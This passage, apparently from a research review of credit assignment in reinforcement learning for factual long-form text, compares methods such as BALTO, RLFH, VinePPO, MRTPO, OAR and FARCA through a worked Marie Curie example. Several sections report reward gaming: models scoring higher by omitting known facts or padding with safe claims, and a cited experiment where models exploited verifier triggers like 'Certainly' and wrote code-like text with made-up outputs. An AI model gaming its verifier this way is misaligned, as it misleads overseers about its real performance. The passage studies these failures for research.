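| won the Nobel Prize | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.1 | +0.07 |
| in Physics in 1903 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.07 |
| and | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| in Chemistry in | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1912 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |

The penalty moves probability from "1912" to the other candidates at position 20, and none of it can go to "Warsaw". So Li and colleagues' description of the balance as moving probability from hallucinated content to faithful content is only loosely true. The effects on probability don't balance either. The penalty lowers the logit of "1912" by 0.7, as in the earlier calculation, while a reward of 1/15 raises the logit of "1903" by about 0.013 if its probability is 0.8.

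The rule has three special cases:

- If a response has no false tokens, all its advantages are 0.
- If it has false tokens but no true claims, it gets only the penalties. This happens to the Curie sentence if the evaluator returns it as one incorrect item.
- If it has more false tokens than true ones, the rewards exceed 1. With twelve false tokens and three true ones, each true token gets +4. Li and colleagues' statement that all advantages lie between −1 and 1 assumes that errors are rare.

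The case without errors matters most in the Curie group, where two of the four rollouts are fully true. GRPO gives each of them +1, but BALTO gives them 0, so the correct year "1911" in those rollouts gets no reward. BALTO would reward it only in a response that also contained a mistake.

Li and colleagues suggest using the balanced scores as rewards in PPO, but they haven't tested this, and they note that the advantages might not add up to zero. The Curie sentence shows how large the imbalance can be. With +1/15 on each of the first fifteen tokens and −1 on the last, the undiscounted future rewards are 0 for "Marie", −0.27 for "Warsaw", −0.93 for "1903" and −1 from "and" onwards. No token has a positive total, because the penalty comes after all the rewards. The value network would have to learn to offset this pattern before PPO could reinforce true claims.

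### Short answers and padding

Token scores also affect how much a model writes. If tokens in false claims get −1 and all others get 0, a response without claims is never penalized. A model can then raise its score by leaving out facts, including those it knows.

Rewarding every true claim by a fixed amount instead favours continuing over stopping, even when the reader learns nothing new. At the end of the Curie sentence, the policy can stop or add a safe claim, such as "Marie Curie was a scientist". Each token in the extra claim gets +1, while the end-of-text token gets 0 because it belongs to no claim. Over many rollouts, the extra claim becomes more likely. In the Curie sentence itself, the +1 rewards would total +15, against a penalty of −1 for the wrong year.

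BALTO avoids this because the total reward depends on the number of false tokens. Another true claim of five tokens would lower the reward per true token from 1/15 to 1/20 and leave the total at 1. To avoid the same problem, Li and colleagues set the advantages of error-free responses to zero, which removes the model's incentive to fill them with redundant safe claims.

They tested these choices by training Qwen3-8B with different rewards for true tokens. On the financial questions of FinLLM-Eval, the results were:

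| Reward for each true token | Faithfulness | Informativeness | Q-Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| N− / N+ (BALTO) | 92.5% | 57.9% | 53.6% |
| None | 78.2% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| Fixed at 0.3 | 40.6% | 62.4% | 25.3% |
| Fixed at 1 | 49.6% | 77.4% | 38.4% |
| Half of N− / N+ | 87.5% | 43.4% | 38.0% |
| Twice N− / N+ | 90.2% | 54.1% | 48.8% |

Without a reward for true tokens, informativeness fell to 36.1%, which is consistent with the argument about penalties. Faithfulness fell too, perhaps because penalizing incorrect figures also affected similar correct ones, and no reward offset this. With fixed rewards, more responses kept as many claims as the untrained model's, but at most half were free of errors. The untrained model's faithfulness was 34.6%, so a fixed reward of 0.3 removed most of the benefit of training.

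If half of a response's tokens are in true claims and 2.77% are false (the average in the pilot study), BALTO's balanced reward is about 0.055. A fixed reward of 0.3 is about five times as large, and the other fixed reward is about eighteen times as large.

On RAGTruth, a fixed reward of 1 also raised informativeness from 71.1% to 89.8%, but lowered faithfulness from 98.4% to 72.2%. On ConFiQA, whose questions come with deliberately counterfactual documents, it lowered both. Informativeness here is based on the number of claims, so a model can raise it as much by adding obvious facts as by adding useful ones.

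Some results do not fit the account of length. A reward of 1 did better than 0.3 on both measures on FinLLM-Eval, and doubling the balanced reward slightly reduced informativeness. Li and colleagues report only one result per setting, so it is hard to tell how much of the smaller differences is due to chance.

They also present the fixed rewards as a test of RLFH's design within GRPO, but the comparison leaves out an important part of RLFH, the value estimate that PPO subtracts from the reward to get the advantage. If the policy almost always gives Curie's birthplace correctly, the estimate is already close to +1, so a reward of +1 for "Warsaw" gives it almost no advantage. In the experiment, "Warsaw" would get the full +1 as its advantage every time.

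RLFH relies on its informativeness reward to prevent short answers. With the truthfulness reward alone, stating a claim would raise Qwen2.5-7B's expected reward only if the claim had more than a 79% chance of being correct (1.7 / 2.15). The informativeness reward lowers this threshold to about 64% for a fourth claim rated 3 in a sentence that already has three such claims. For the only claim in a new sentence, the threshold is about 37%, because the logarithm restarts with each sentence. Four one-claim sentences would receive an informativeness reward of 2.69, compared with 1.66 for one sentence with all four claims. So the formula encourages short sentences and allows some poorly supported guesses.

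Training still made the models more cautious overall. Wen and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B answered 73% of biography prompts before training and 59% after. Its average number of correct facts per response fell from 20.9 to 17.5, and its average number of incorrect facts fell from 23.1 to 15.5. Llama 3.1 8B answered 84% of the prompts before training and 79% after.

FSPO gives positive advantages to supported sentences even in bad rollouts, which could also encourage padding. But Li and Ng found that models trained with FSPO wrote responses about as long as models trained with ordinary GRPO did. One reason may be that both methods divide each response's update by its length, so extra sentences reduce the weight on every token. Another approach is to control length separately. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trains models to write factual long answers,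 adds a penalty for excessively long or redundant responses and a reward from a model of human preferences.

### How much noise BALTO removes

Li and colleagues argue that BALTO also makes training more stable, and they prove a result about the variance of its gradient. For each token, let g be the gradient of its log-probability. Broadcasting adds up the g of all T tokens with the same weight A, while BALTO adds up only those of false and true factual tokens, with its own weights. The proof makes two assumptions, both for responses with the same length, reward and token labels:

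- The gradients of all tokens vary in the same way. Formally, the covariance of any two is a single matrix Σ multiplied by their correlation.
- The correlation between pairs of different tokens is zero or positive on average.

With σ² for the trace of Σ, the variance of a single token's gradient, the proof gives two bounds:

variance with broadcasting ≥ T × σ²

variance with BALTO ≤ 4 × E[(N−)²] × σ²

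The 4 comes from the balance. The penalties and rewards each have a total size of N−, so the weights add up to 2N− if their signs are ignored. In the worst case all the gradients reinforce one another and the variance grows with the square of that total. BALTO's variance is therefore certain to be lower if four times the average of (N−)² is less than T. If every response has the same number of false tokens, this means

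N− < √T / 2

The Curie sentence meets the condition because its one false token is below the limit of √20 / 2, or about 2.2. A 400-token response must have fewer than 10 false tokens, but at the pilot study's average rate of 2.77% it would have about 11. The limit grows only with the square root of the length, so at this rate the guarantee fails for responses longer than about 325 tokens. At the median rate of 1.87%, a 400-token response would have seven or eight false tokens and would meet the condition.

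BALTO can have lower variance than broadcasting even when the condition fails. If the token gradients were uncorrelated, the variance for a 400-token response with 11 false tokens and 200 true ones would be about 12σ² with BALTO and 400σ² with broadcasting. Real gradients probably fall between this case and the worst case.

The theorem also applies only to the sums before clipping and division by length, so it doesn't fully cover the variance of an actual training step. GRPO divides by all T tokens, but BALTO divides only by the number of true and false factual tokens, which makes its updates larger. If half of a 400-token response consists of such tokens, the guaranteed limit drops from 10 false tokens to 5.

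The theorem also doesn't establish which method has the lower total variance, because it bounds only one of the two parts of that variance. It bounds how much the gradient varies among responses with the same reward and labels, but not how much the average gradient differs from one set of labels to another. Li and colleagues state these limits and call the result a motivation for BALTO, not a guarantee. Low variance is also not enough by itself, since a method that never updated the model would have zero variance.

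The second theorem concerns the beginning and end of training. Suppose GRPO gives a reward of 1 to fully faithful responses and 0 to all others, and let p be the probability of a faithful response. The expected GRPO gradient scales with √(p(1 − p)), so it approaches zero when almost every response contains an error. When almost every response is faithful, the advantage of a rare faulty one, −√(p / (1 − p)), grows without limit in magnitude. BALTO's expected gradient is proportional to 1 − p, so it is largest when the model makes the most mistakes.

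Both extremes are less serious in the experiments than in the theorem. Qwen3-8B started with a faithfulness of 34.6% on FinLLM-Eval. At that value of p, √(p(1 − p)) is 0.48, close to its maximum of 0.5, although p may be near zero for some prompts. With eight rollouts per prompt, the penalty can't go below about −2.6, the figure given earlier. The theorem also assumes an all-or-nothing reward. If GRPO instead uses the share of correct claims as the reward, a response with one error can score higher than a response with ten.

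During training on RAGTruth, Li and colleagues measured an average gradient norm of 0.020 with BALTO and between 0.145 and 0.214 with the GRPO methods. They attribute BALTO's smaller gradients to less noise, but smaller weights would also produce them. For the Curie sentence, BALTO's weights have a total size of 2/16, or 0.125, after division by the number of factual tokens, while broadcasting an advantage of −1 gives a total of 1. Fully true responses add nothing to BALTO's gradient, which lowers the average further. To separate noise from size, the researchers would have to compare how much each method's gradient varies relative to its mean.

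Li and colleagues also counted how many of the model's parameters had changed. BALTO changed about 12% of them and reached 98% faithfulness on RAGTruth, while GRPO with the all-or-nothing reward changed about 17% and reached 93%. They suggest that BALTO concentrates on the parameters responsible for hallucinations and so carries less risk of damaging other abilities. The count can't confirm this, because it omits updates too small to alter a parameter's stored value after rounding and doesn't identify what the changed parameters do.

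## The token that states an error and the token that led to it

Alignment finds the words in which a response expresses a claim. Credit assignment, the corresponding problem in reinforcement learning, is to find which of the model's choices changed the expected score. The two can identify different tokens. In the Curie sentence, "1912" states the error, but the choice that led to giving a year came one token earlier, when the model wrote "in" after "Chemistry" instead of ending the sentence.

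### The exact advantage of a token

PPO's value network estimates how much each token changes the expected score. The exact advantage uses the true expected score, V, which is the average over all the ways the policy might continue, weighted by their probabilities. For a score that arrives only when the claim is complete, the formula is

A(token) = V(after the token) − V(before the token)

Suppose, with invented probabilities, that after "in Chemistry in" the policy writes "1911" with probability 0.6 and "1912" with probability 0.4. The claim scores +1 with "1911" and −1 with "1912", so the expected score before the year is written is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Writing "1912" lowers the expected score to −1, so its advantage is −1.2. The advantage of "1911" would have been +0.8.

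Suppose that one token earlier, after "in Chemistry", the policy ends the sentence half the time. The response then makes the true claim that Curie won the Chemistry prize, which scores +1. The other half of the time, the policy writes "in", and the expected score is then 0.2. The expected score before "in" is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, so "in" has an advantage of 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4.

| Text so far | Expected score | Advantage of the last token |
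|---|---|---|
| … in Chemistry | 0.6 | (starting point) |
| … in Chemistry in | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| … in Chemistry in 1912 | −1 | −1.2 |

The two advantages add up to −1.6, which is the final score of −1 minus the 0.6 expected after "Chemistry". Over a whole response, the exact advantages add up to the final score minus the score expected at the prompt, so no part of a penalty is counted twice.

Span-based credit fails to give "in" the penalty it should get. BALTO gives that token 0 because it isn't part of the error. Giving every token in a span its claim's score does worse, because "in" then gets +1 in the 60% of cases that continue with "1911" and −1 in the other 40%. That averages +0.2, compared with 0 for the end-of-text token, so training would make the model more likely to add a year even though adding one lowers the expected score.

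Broadcasting gives each choice a signal with the correct sign on average. Among rollouts that share the text up to "Chemistry", those that stop there score 1 and those that continue average 0.2. Subtracting the overall average of 0.6 gives +0.4 for stopping and −0.4 for "in", which equal the true advantages. In practice, the signal for "in" also includes random variation from every other token in the rollout. Span-based credit removes much of that noise but can introduce bias.

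Whether "in" should get a penalty depends on how the extractor counts claims. If it lists the field and the year as separate claims, stopping at "Chemistry" scores 1, adding the right year scores 2 and adding the wrong one scores 0. The expected score is then 1.1 before "in" and 1.2 after it, so "in" has an advantage of +0.1. Under this scoring, giving a year raises the expected score whenever the model has more than a 50% chance of getting it right.

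The advantage also changes with the policy. Under the original scoring, if training raised the probability of "1911" to 0.9, the advantage of "in" would shrink from −0.4 to −0.1. The penalty discourages the model from committing to a date it is likely to get wrong, and it shrinks as the correct date becomes more probable.

### Errors that lead to more errors

The token that states an error can come many tokens after the one that led to it. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 1,500 yes/no questions about whether a number is prime, whether a senator from a given state attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. ChatGPT began 98% of its responses with "Yes" or "No", and GPT-4 began 96% that way. Average accuracy was 40% for ChatGPT and 17% for GPT-4, and the models then justified their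 wrong answers with further false claims.

For example, GPT-4 denied that 9677 is prime and supported this with the false equation 13 × 745 = 9677. When the researchers asked about such supporting claims in a new session, GPT-4 recognized 87% of them as false and ChatGPT 67%. The models often had the knowledge to avoid the second error but made it because of the first. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models had to answer a multi-step question in one token, then kept the rest of the response consistent with that answer.

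Suppose, again with invented probabilities, that a policy answers "Yes" 30% of the time and scores +1. The other 70% of the time it answers "No", always adds a false factorization and scores −1. The expected score at the start is −0.4, so "No" has an advantage of −0.6. The "13" that follows has an advantage of 0, because the policy always writes a false factorization after "No", so the expected score is already −1. A penalty on "13 × 745" mostly moves probability to other false factorizations.

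In this case a claim checker would catch the cause, since "No" asserts that 9677 isn't prime. But it would also penalize the factorization, as if the model had made two independent mistakes. The exact advantage of "13" would be slightly negative if the policy sometimes withdrew its answer before giving factors. Zhang and colleagues saw GPT-4 correct itself in a few cases.

Prompting the models to reason step by step before answering removed most of the errors, including all those on the senator questions. But when GPT-4 still answered incorrectly, about 95% of those responses contained a snowballed error, now caused by a mistake in the reasoning.

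Zhang and colleagues expected the same effect in open-ended text, where the evidence is mixed. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, tested it with biographies by GPT-4o. They made the first sentence false, for example by changing Harrison Ford's date of birth, and had the model continue from there:

| Share of facts supported | Original first sentence | Altered first sentence |
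|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 97.1% | 83.0% |
| Second sentence | 92.0% | 91.5% |
| All sentences after the first | 90.8% | 91.2% |

The false sentence hardly affected the rest. In unaltered biographies, the correlation between errors in consecutive facts was only about 0.1, and errors farther apart were not significantly correlated.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found a stronger link in open-weight Qwen3 models. When one claim was unsupported, the next was more likely to be unsupported too, by a factor of 1.08 in the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) and 1.71 in one with 8 billion. This held in responses that mixed supported and unsupported claims, which limits the influence of topics on which a model has no information. But neighbouring claims may still concern the same obscure part of a topic, and a model can get both wrong without one error causing the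 other.

Chakrabarti therefore also intervened after the first unsupported claim, adjusting the model's next-token probabilities to reduce the spread of its disagreements with a stronger model. This removed 35% to 74% of the unsupported claims in the rest of the response. But the adjustment uses the stronger model's probabilities at the later tokens, so it may have prevented those errors directly instead of breaking their link to the first one.

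The altered biographies test more directly whether one error causes another, but a wrong birth date constrains little of what follows, unlike a wrong answer to a yes/no question, which constrains the whole explanation. Model size doesn't seem to explain the difference in results, because Chakrabarti found that the effect grew with size, and GPT-4o is presumably larger than his Qwen3 models.

Errors spread most clearly when a later claim uses an earlier one as its premise. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) attributes this snowballing to false premises in the preceding text, which strengthen the model's association with a false continuation. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes the same risk in models that reason before answering, where an unreliable step can carry over into the final answer.

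Suppose the Curie sentence continued "in Chemistry in 1912, nine years after her first". "Nine" is false, because the prizes were eight years apart, but it follows correctly from "1912". If the policy always subtracts correctly, both claims are true when it writes "1911" and both are false when it writes "1912". With the earlier probabilities, the expected total before the model writes the year is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4, so "1912" has an advantage of −2 − 0.4 = −2.4, while "nine" has an advantage of 0. Span-based credit would penalize both words, and the penalty on "nine" would make the model less likely to subtract correctly from the year it had written.

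### Resampling the rest of the response

The most direct way to estimate V is to stop a response partway, let the policy finish it several times and average the scores. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, do this instead of training a value network. For a prefix, the text up to some point, they sample K continuations and compute

V ≈ (1/K) × Σ score of continuation k

The advantage is the difference between the estimates for two successive prefixes. The method needs only the policy and a way to score its output. The estimate is unbiased for any K, but it is noisy when K is small.

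Kazemnejad and colleagues used nine continuations per prefix to train two models, with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. Each training iteration took up to five times as long as with PPO for the smaller model and twice as long for the larger one. But the models needed fewer iterations, so the smaller one matched PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time and the larger one in about two-thirds, and both then surpassed it.

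The same experiments raise doubts about value networks. For most of training, PPO's value network picked the best of five possible next steps at a rate close to chance. RLFH also depends on a value network. Its more frequent rewards may make the network's task easier, but Wen and colleagues don't report how accurate the network is.

To save computation, Kazemnejad and colleagues gave all tokens in a reasoning step the same advantage instead of estimating one for each token. If a sentence counted as a step, all the tokens in the Curie sentence, including "in" and "1912", would share an advantage. Estimating separate advantages for those two tokens requires resampling within the sentence.

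Small differences between neighbouring tokens are hard to measure. In the Curie example, the variance of the score is 0.64 before "in" and 0.96 after it. With nine continuations from each prefix, the estimated advantage of "in" has a standard error of √((0.64 + 0.96) / 9), or about 0.42, which is about as large as the advantage itself (−0.4). Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take 160 continuations per prefix. Training can tolerate some of this noise because it averages out over many rollouts.

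Fact-checking is a bigger obstacle. Checking a mathematics answer only requires comparing it with a reference, but every resampled biography needs its own claims and verdicts. Nine continuations from every token of a 400-token biography make 3,600 texts. Zhao and colleagues measured what three automatic fact-checkers cost per biography, which gives these upper estimates for a single rollout:

| Fact-checker | Cost per biography | 3,600 continuations | 180 continuations (nine for each of 20 sentences) |
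|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | $0.021 | $76 | $4 |
| BAFE | $0.067 | $241 | $12 |
| SAFE | $0.493 | $1,775 | $89 |

BAFE is Zhao and colleagues' system, and SAFE is an earlier one that searches the web several times for each fact. The true cost would be lower because continuations from late prefixes add few new claims. Checking against supplied documents, as BALTO does, avoids web searches. Fact-checking can also be slow. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports that VeriScore, another fact-checker, can take several minutes to verify one response.

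Other methods score the prefix without completing it. *TPPO* (2026) improves the value network, which requires no extra continuations, but it is also a method for reasoning tasks. *PrefixNLI* (2025) trains a model to judge whether an unfinished text is consistent with a source document. The model doesn't complete the text because a guessed ending adds noise and computation. It could flag "1912" as soon as it appears, but probably not the "in" before it, since "in Chemistry in" contradicts nothing yet. *PrefixNLI* suggests using these judgments in token-level reinforcement learning but leaves that to future work.

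### Replaying the response with the verifier's information

*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents MRTPO, a method that avoids generating new text. MRTPO needs a text version of the information the verifier bases each reward on. For a database query, that might be the correct query or the error message the database returned.

The policy processes its finished response twice, once with all the verifiers' information added to the prompt and once with the information for one reward removed. At each position t, MRTPO compares the two next-token distributions using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1 in the normalized form used here. If q(t) is this distance and q̄ its average over the response, the token's weight is

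w(t) = (1 − β) + β × q(t) / q̄

Zhai and colleagues set β to 0.5 and multiply each reward's advantage by these weights. The weights average 1, so the response's total advantage stays the same. Every token keeps at least half of the advantage that broadcasting would give it.

In an invented version of the Curie example, the verifier's information is "Marie Curie received the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911". Adding it raises the probability of "1911" at position 20 from 0.6 to 0.95 and lowers the probability of "1912" from 0.4 to 0.05, which gives a distance of about 0.37. If the distance at each of the other nineteen positions is 0.02, "1912" gets a weight of about 5.5 and the others get about 0.76 each. With an advantage of −1, the penalty on the wrong year is about seven times as large as on any other word, but the correct words together still receive most of the total penalty.

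Zhai and colleagues compared MRTPO with GDPO, a variant of GRPO that normalizes each reward separately but broadcasts the result:

- On database queries, average accuracy rose from 67.3% to 68.6% for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 71.6% to 73.2% for a 7-billion-parameter one.
- On IFBench, a test of following instructions with several constraints, the gains were 2.4 and 3.2 percentage points.
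- On calls to software tools, final accuracy was close to GDPO's, but one model learned the required format much sooner. After ten training steps it used the format in 97% of test cases, compared with 2% for GDPO.

Randomly shuffling the weights within each response removed the gain on database queries, so the gain depended on which tokens got which weights. The extra processing lengthened each training step by only 10% to 20%, partly because MRTPO skips rewards that are the same for every rollout in a group.

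Replay can give weight to tokens that come before the error. In the tool-calling experiments, the weight for correctness fell mostly on the reasoning about which call to make, not on the name of the function. In the prime number example, adding "9677 is prime" should sharply change the prediction at "No". But adding that Curie won in 1911 should not make the model more likely to stop after "Chemistry", and might make it more likely to write "in". MRTPO measures whether the added information would have changed the choice of a token, not whether that choice lowered the expected score.

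The method hasn't been tested on factuality. Zhai and colleagues used rewards that a program can check, and they leave verdicts from language models to future work. A factual verifier can usually supply a passage, but if a claim is invented and no source mentions it, the verifier can report only that it found no support.

### Masking tokens and using gradients

*Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* proposes OAR, a method that measures how strongly each token influences the final answer. It needs only the response and the position of the answer. One version, OAR-P, replaces each token in turn with a blank and measures how far the model's probabilities for the answer shift. The other, OAR-G, adds a little random noise to the internal representations of all the tokens, then uses a single gradient calculation to estimate how sensitive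 the answer is to each one.

OAR turns the results into weights that reduce the advantage of tokens with little influence and increase the advantage of tokens with more, while keeping the response's total advantage the same. For Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 51.3% with ordinary GRPO to 53.7% with OAR-P and 53.2% with OAR-G. Random weights gave 51.1%. OAR-P took 4.2 times as long per token to train as GRPO, and OAR-G took 1.4 times as long.

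The researchers also tested whether the influential tokens decided the outcome. They replaced a token in a correct solution with the model's second choice, let the model finish the solution and checked whether the answer became wrong. In 500 solutions, both versions of OAR found more of these decisive tokens than a ranking by the model's uncertainty.

The gain depends on how OAR converts influence into weights. On the benchmark MATH500, one setting of OAR-G raised accuracy from 75.8% to 78.1%, but another lowered it to 74.2%. Increasing the weights of influential tokens without reducing any others lowered accuracy to 61.3% in a run that became unstable.

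A biography has no final answer, so a factual version of OAR would need an outcome for each claim. Suppose the outcome for claim D is its year. Masking "Chemistry" could make the model predict 1903, the year of the Physics prize, so "Chemistry" would count as highly influential. In a rollout with a negative advantage, it would receive a large penalty, although it is correct and the right year depends on it. This is because OAR measures how much a token influences the outcome, but not whether it makes the answer better or worse.

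### Cheap labels or costly causes

| Method | Needs besides the response | Reported extra cost | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Span-based credit | Verdicts on claims and their spans | 3% more evaluator time to mark errors (BALTO) | Factuality |
| Resampling | A score for every continuation | Iterations up to 2 or 5 times as long, depending on the model | Mathematics |
| Replay (MRTPO) | The verifier's information as text | 10–20% longer training steps | Database queries, instructions, tool calls |
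| Masking (OAR-P) | A final answer | 4.2 times the training time per token | Mathematics |
| Gradients (OAR-G) | A final answer | 1.4 times the training time per token | Mathematics |

Span-based credit is also easier to inspect. A person can compare "1912" with a source and see why it received a penalty, but can't check a penalty of −0.4 on "in" that way, because that penalty depends on everything the model might have written next.

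Penalizing a function word can be justified. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) proposes that changing a single token can send a response in a different direction, and that some of these tokens may be unexpected. A story that begins "Billy woke up in a" might become one about a holiday, while "Billy woke up in the" might lead to science fiction. Similarly, whether "in" follows "Chemistry" can determine whether the sentence gives a year. But the parameters that produce "in" here also produce it elsewhere, so a noisy penalty could make the model leave out dates it would have gotten right.

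A training system could combine the approaches by using spans to find false claims, then resampling only from the few prefixes just before each error. For claim D, sampling 160 continuations from each of the two prefixes around "in" would produce 320 short texts. Each would stop at the end of the sentence, and only one claim in it would need checking. Doing this for every error in every rollout would still take a lot of compute, but a trainer could do it for a sample to find out how often the penalty belongs on an earlier token. Resampling only near the error would miss causes further back, such as a "No" at the start of a long explanation.

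## Wrong verdicts and how much to trust them

In the earlier example, the response gives the correct year, 1911, but the verifier wrongly rejects claim B, about Curie's birth in 1867. With correct verdicts, BALTO would have left this error-free response alone. Instead, "1867" gets a reward of −1, and 17 other tokens share a reward of +1. The update makes the correct birth year less likely and false years more likely.

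Broadcasting dilutes such a mistake. In a biography with 20 true claims, one wrong rejection lowers the mean claim score from 1 to 0.9. The response may still score above the rest of its group, and then "1867" becomes more likely along with everything else in it. But dilution only helps if the verifier's mistakes are scattered. If the verifier rejects "1867" every time, rollouts that leave the year out score slightly higher, so broadcasting also teaches the model to omit it, only more slowly.

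A wrong score can reach a token in four ways:

- The extractor changes the claim. In the magazine example from RLFH's extraction prompt, the claim about the founder drops the word "possibly", so the verifier judges a firmer statement than the model made.
- The verifier lacks the evidence. A search might return a page about Curie's research that doesn't give her birth year.
- The verifier misjudges the evidence. It might read that Curie's daughter Irène won the Chemistry prize in 1935 and accept that year for her mother.
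- Alignment sends a correct verdict to the wrong words, as when a reordered version of claim D leads to a penalty on "Chemistry".

A stronger verifier would mainly help with the third problem. The others require better extraction, search or alignment.

### What BALTO's human check found

In the study of 90 samples that also tested error localization, Li and colleagues had annotators check the two earlier steps:

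| Step | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting claims | 98.4% | 88.8% |
| Judging claims false | 81.3% | 92.4% |

Almost everything the evaluator extracted was a real claim, but it missed about one claim in nine. If it misses true and false claims equally often, it extracts and rejects about 82% of all false claims (0.888 × 0.924). Accepting a false claim does more harm than failing to extract it, because BALTO rewards the accepted claim's tokens if the response contains another error.

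About 19% of the claims the evaluator marks as false are actually true, but far fewer than 19% of true claims receive a penalty. If 500 of 10,000 claims are false, the evaluator catches 462 of them and, at this precision, also marks about 106 of the 9,500 true claims as false, or 1.1%.

That rate becomes more important as the model improves. If the evaluator keeps rejecting 1.1% of true claims and catching 92.4% of false ones, its precision falls as errors become rarer:

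| False claims per 10,000 | False claims caught | True claims rejected | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 462 | 106 | 81% |
| 100 | 92 | 111 | 45% |
| 50 | 46 | 111 | 29% |

Late in training, most penalties would then fall on true claims. Li and colleagues prove that BALTO's updates fade as errors disappear, but their theorem assumes correct labels. With these error rates, wrong rejections would keep the updates going.

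The rate of wrong rejections appears to have been lower on RAGTruth, where the evaluator found no false claim in 98.4% of the trained Qwen3-8B's responses. At a 1.1% rate and ten claims per response, it would have flagged about 11% of fully true responses. The evaluator may be more accurate on RAGTruth than on the other two benchmarks in the human check. Or the model may have learned to make claims the evaluator accepts, by staying closer to the documents' wording or leaving out correct facts that the evaluator tends to reject. Human checks of responses from before and after training could help distinguish these explanations.

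### Equal percentages, unequal numbers of tokens

BALTO's label-noise tests on FinLLM-Eval, mentioned earlier in connection with overlapping claims, lowered both parts of the Q-Score:

| Change to the labels | Faithfulness | Informativeness | Q-Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 57.9% | 53.6% |
| 20% of false tokens lose their label | 87.5% | 55.7% | 48.7% |
| 20% of true tokens labelled false | 76.5% | 43.4% | 33.2% |

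In a 400-token response with 11 false tokens and 200 tokens in true claims, the first change removes about two penalties. The second adds 40, for a total of 51, and nearly four-fifths of the penalized tokens are correct. Because the second change affects far more tokens, the tests don't show that one wrongly penalized token does more harm than one missed error.

BALTO's balancing rule also reacts to the extra penalties. The reward for each remaining true token rises from 11/200, or 0.055, to 51/160, or about 0.32. If the relabelling is random, the average advantage of a true token is

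0.8 × 0.32 − 0.2 × 1 ≈ 0.055

which is the same as before. The larger rewards exactly offset the wrong penalties on average, but the advantages vary much more. Their mean square rises from about 0.003 to 0.28, roughly ninety times as much. The drop in quality therefore probably comes from noise, not from a consistent push in the wrong direction.

A real verifier can produce such a push if it misjudges the same kind of sentence in every rollout. The wrong penalties then fall on the same words each time, and the rewards on other words don't offset them.

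### Random and systematic mistakes

The difference between random and systematic mistakes also matters when a response gets only one reward. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models to add and subtract decimals using a verifier whose errors they controlled. Random errors mostly slowed training. A rule that rejected correct answers in a certain format also mostly slowed training, because the model learned to avoid the format.

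Wrong acceptances were more harmful when the model could trigger them. When the verifier accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", accuracy stopped at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with correct verdicts. When the trigger was "python", the model began writing code-like text with made-up outputs, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. The verifier's error rate at the start of training didn't predict these outcomes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, similarly concludes that whether a model can exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs.

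Wrong rejections may do more harm in factual writing than in arithmetic. A model can write a rejected sum in another format, but if the verifier always rejects a correct year, such as "1867", the model can only reword the claim, give a false year or leave the year out.

Another approach is to estimate the verifier's error rates and correct the updates for them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, use separate rates for wrong acceptances, a, and wrong rejections, b. If errors depend only on whether an answer is correct, they shrink the average difference in reward between correct and incorrect answers by a factor of

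1 − a − b

The values from the BALTO example, a = 7.6% and b = 1.1%, give a factor of 0.91, so random errors at these rates would weaken the signal only slightly. But a correction based on average rates can't identify which verdicts are wrong. Gupta and Joshi report that one such correction, even with the true error rates, failed when the wrong labels came from the model's own mistakes.

### FARCA's reliability weight

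FARCA estimates how far to trust each verdict. Xie and colleagues reason that a good verdict should depend on identifiable evidence, so removing that evidence should change the verifier's score. For each claim, the procedure

1. finds the evidence sentence most similar to the claim, using a model that represents sentences as vectors;
2. removes that sentence and verifies the claim again;
3. takes Δ, the absolute difference between the two signed scores, which can range from 0 to 2;
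4. converts Δ into a weight w between 0 and 1.

The last step uses a sigmoid, an S-shaped function:

w = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Δ − 0.16) / 0.2))

The centre, 0.16, is the median change in a sample of the training data, and a claim with that change gets a weight of 0.5. The temperature, 0.2, controls how quickly the weight rises around the centre. A change of 0.8 gives w = 0.96, and a change of 0.05 gives w = 0.37. Even with no change, w is 0.31, so every verdict gets some weight in FARCA.

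The weight determines how much the verdict counts against the rollout's advantage. The table applies it to four claims with invented verifier scores, in a rollout with an advantage of +0.5:

| Claim and evidence | Score | Score after removal | Δ | w | Claim's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry prize in 1912; one sentence says 1911 | −0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.96 | −0.36 |
| Born in Warsaw; two sentences say so | +0.9 | +0.85 | 0.05 | 0.37 | +0.48 |
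| Kept bees; no sentence mentions it | −0.9 | −0.9 | 0 | 0.31 | +0.21 |
| Chemistry prize in 1935; the verifier misreads a sentence about Irène | +0.8 | −0.6 | 1.4 | 0.998 | +0.40 |

The method works as intended on the first claim. The second gets a low weight because its evidence is repeated, although repetition should make the verdict more trustworthy. This does no harm in a good rollout, but if the rollout's advantage were −0.5, the true claim would get an advantage of −0.15.

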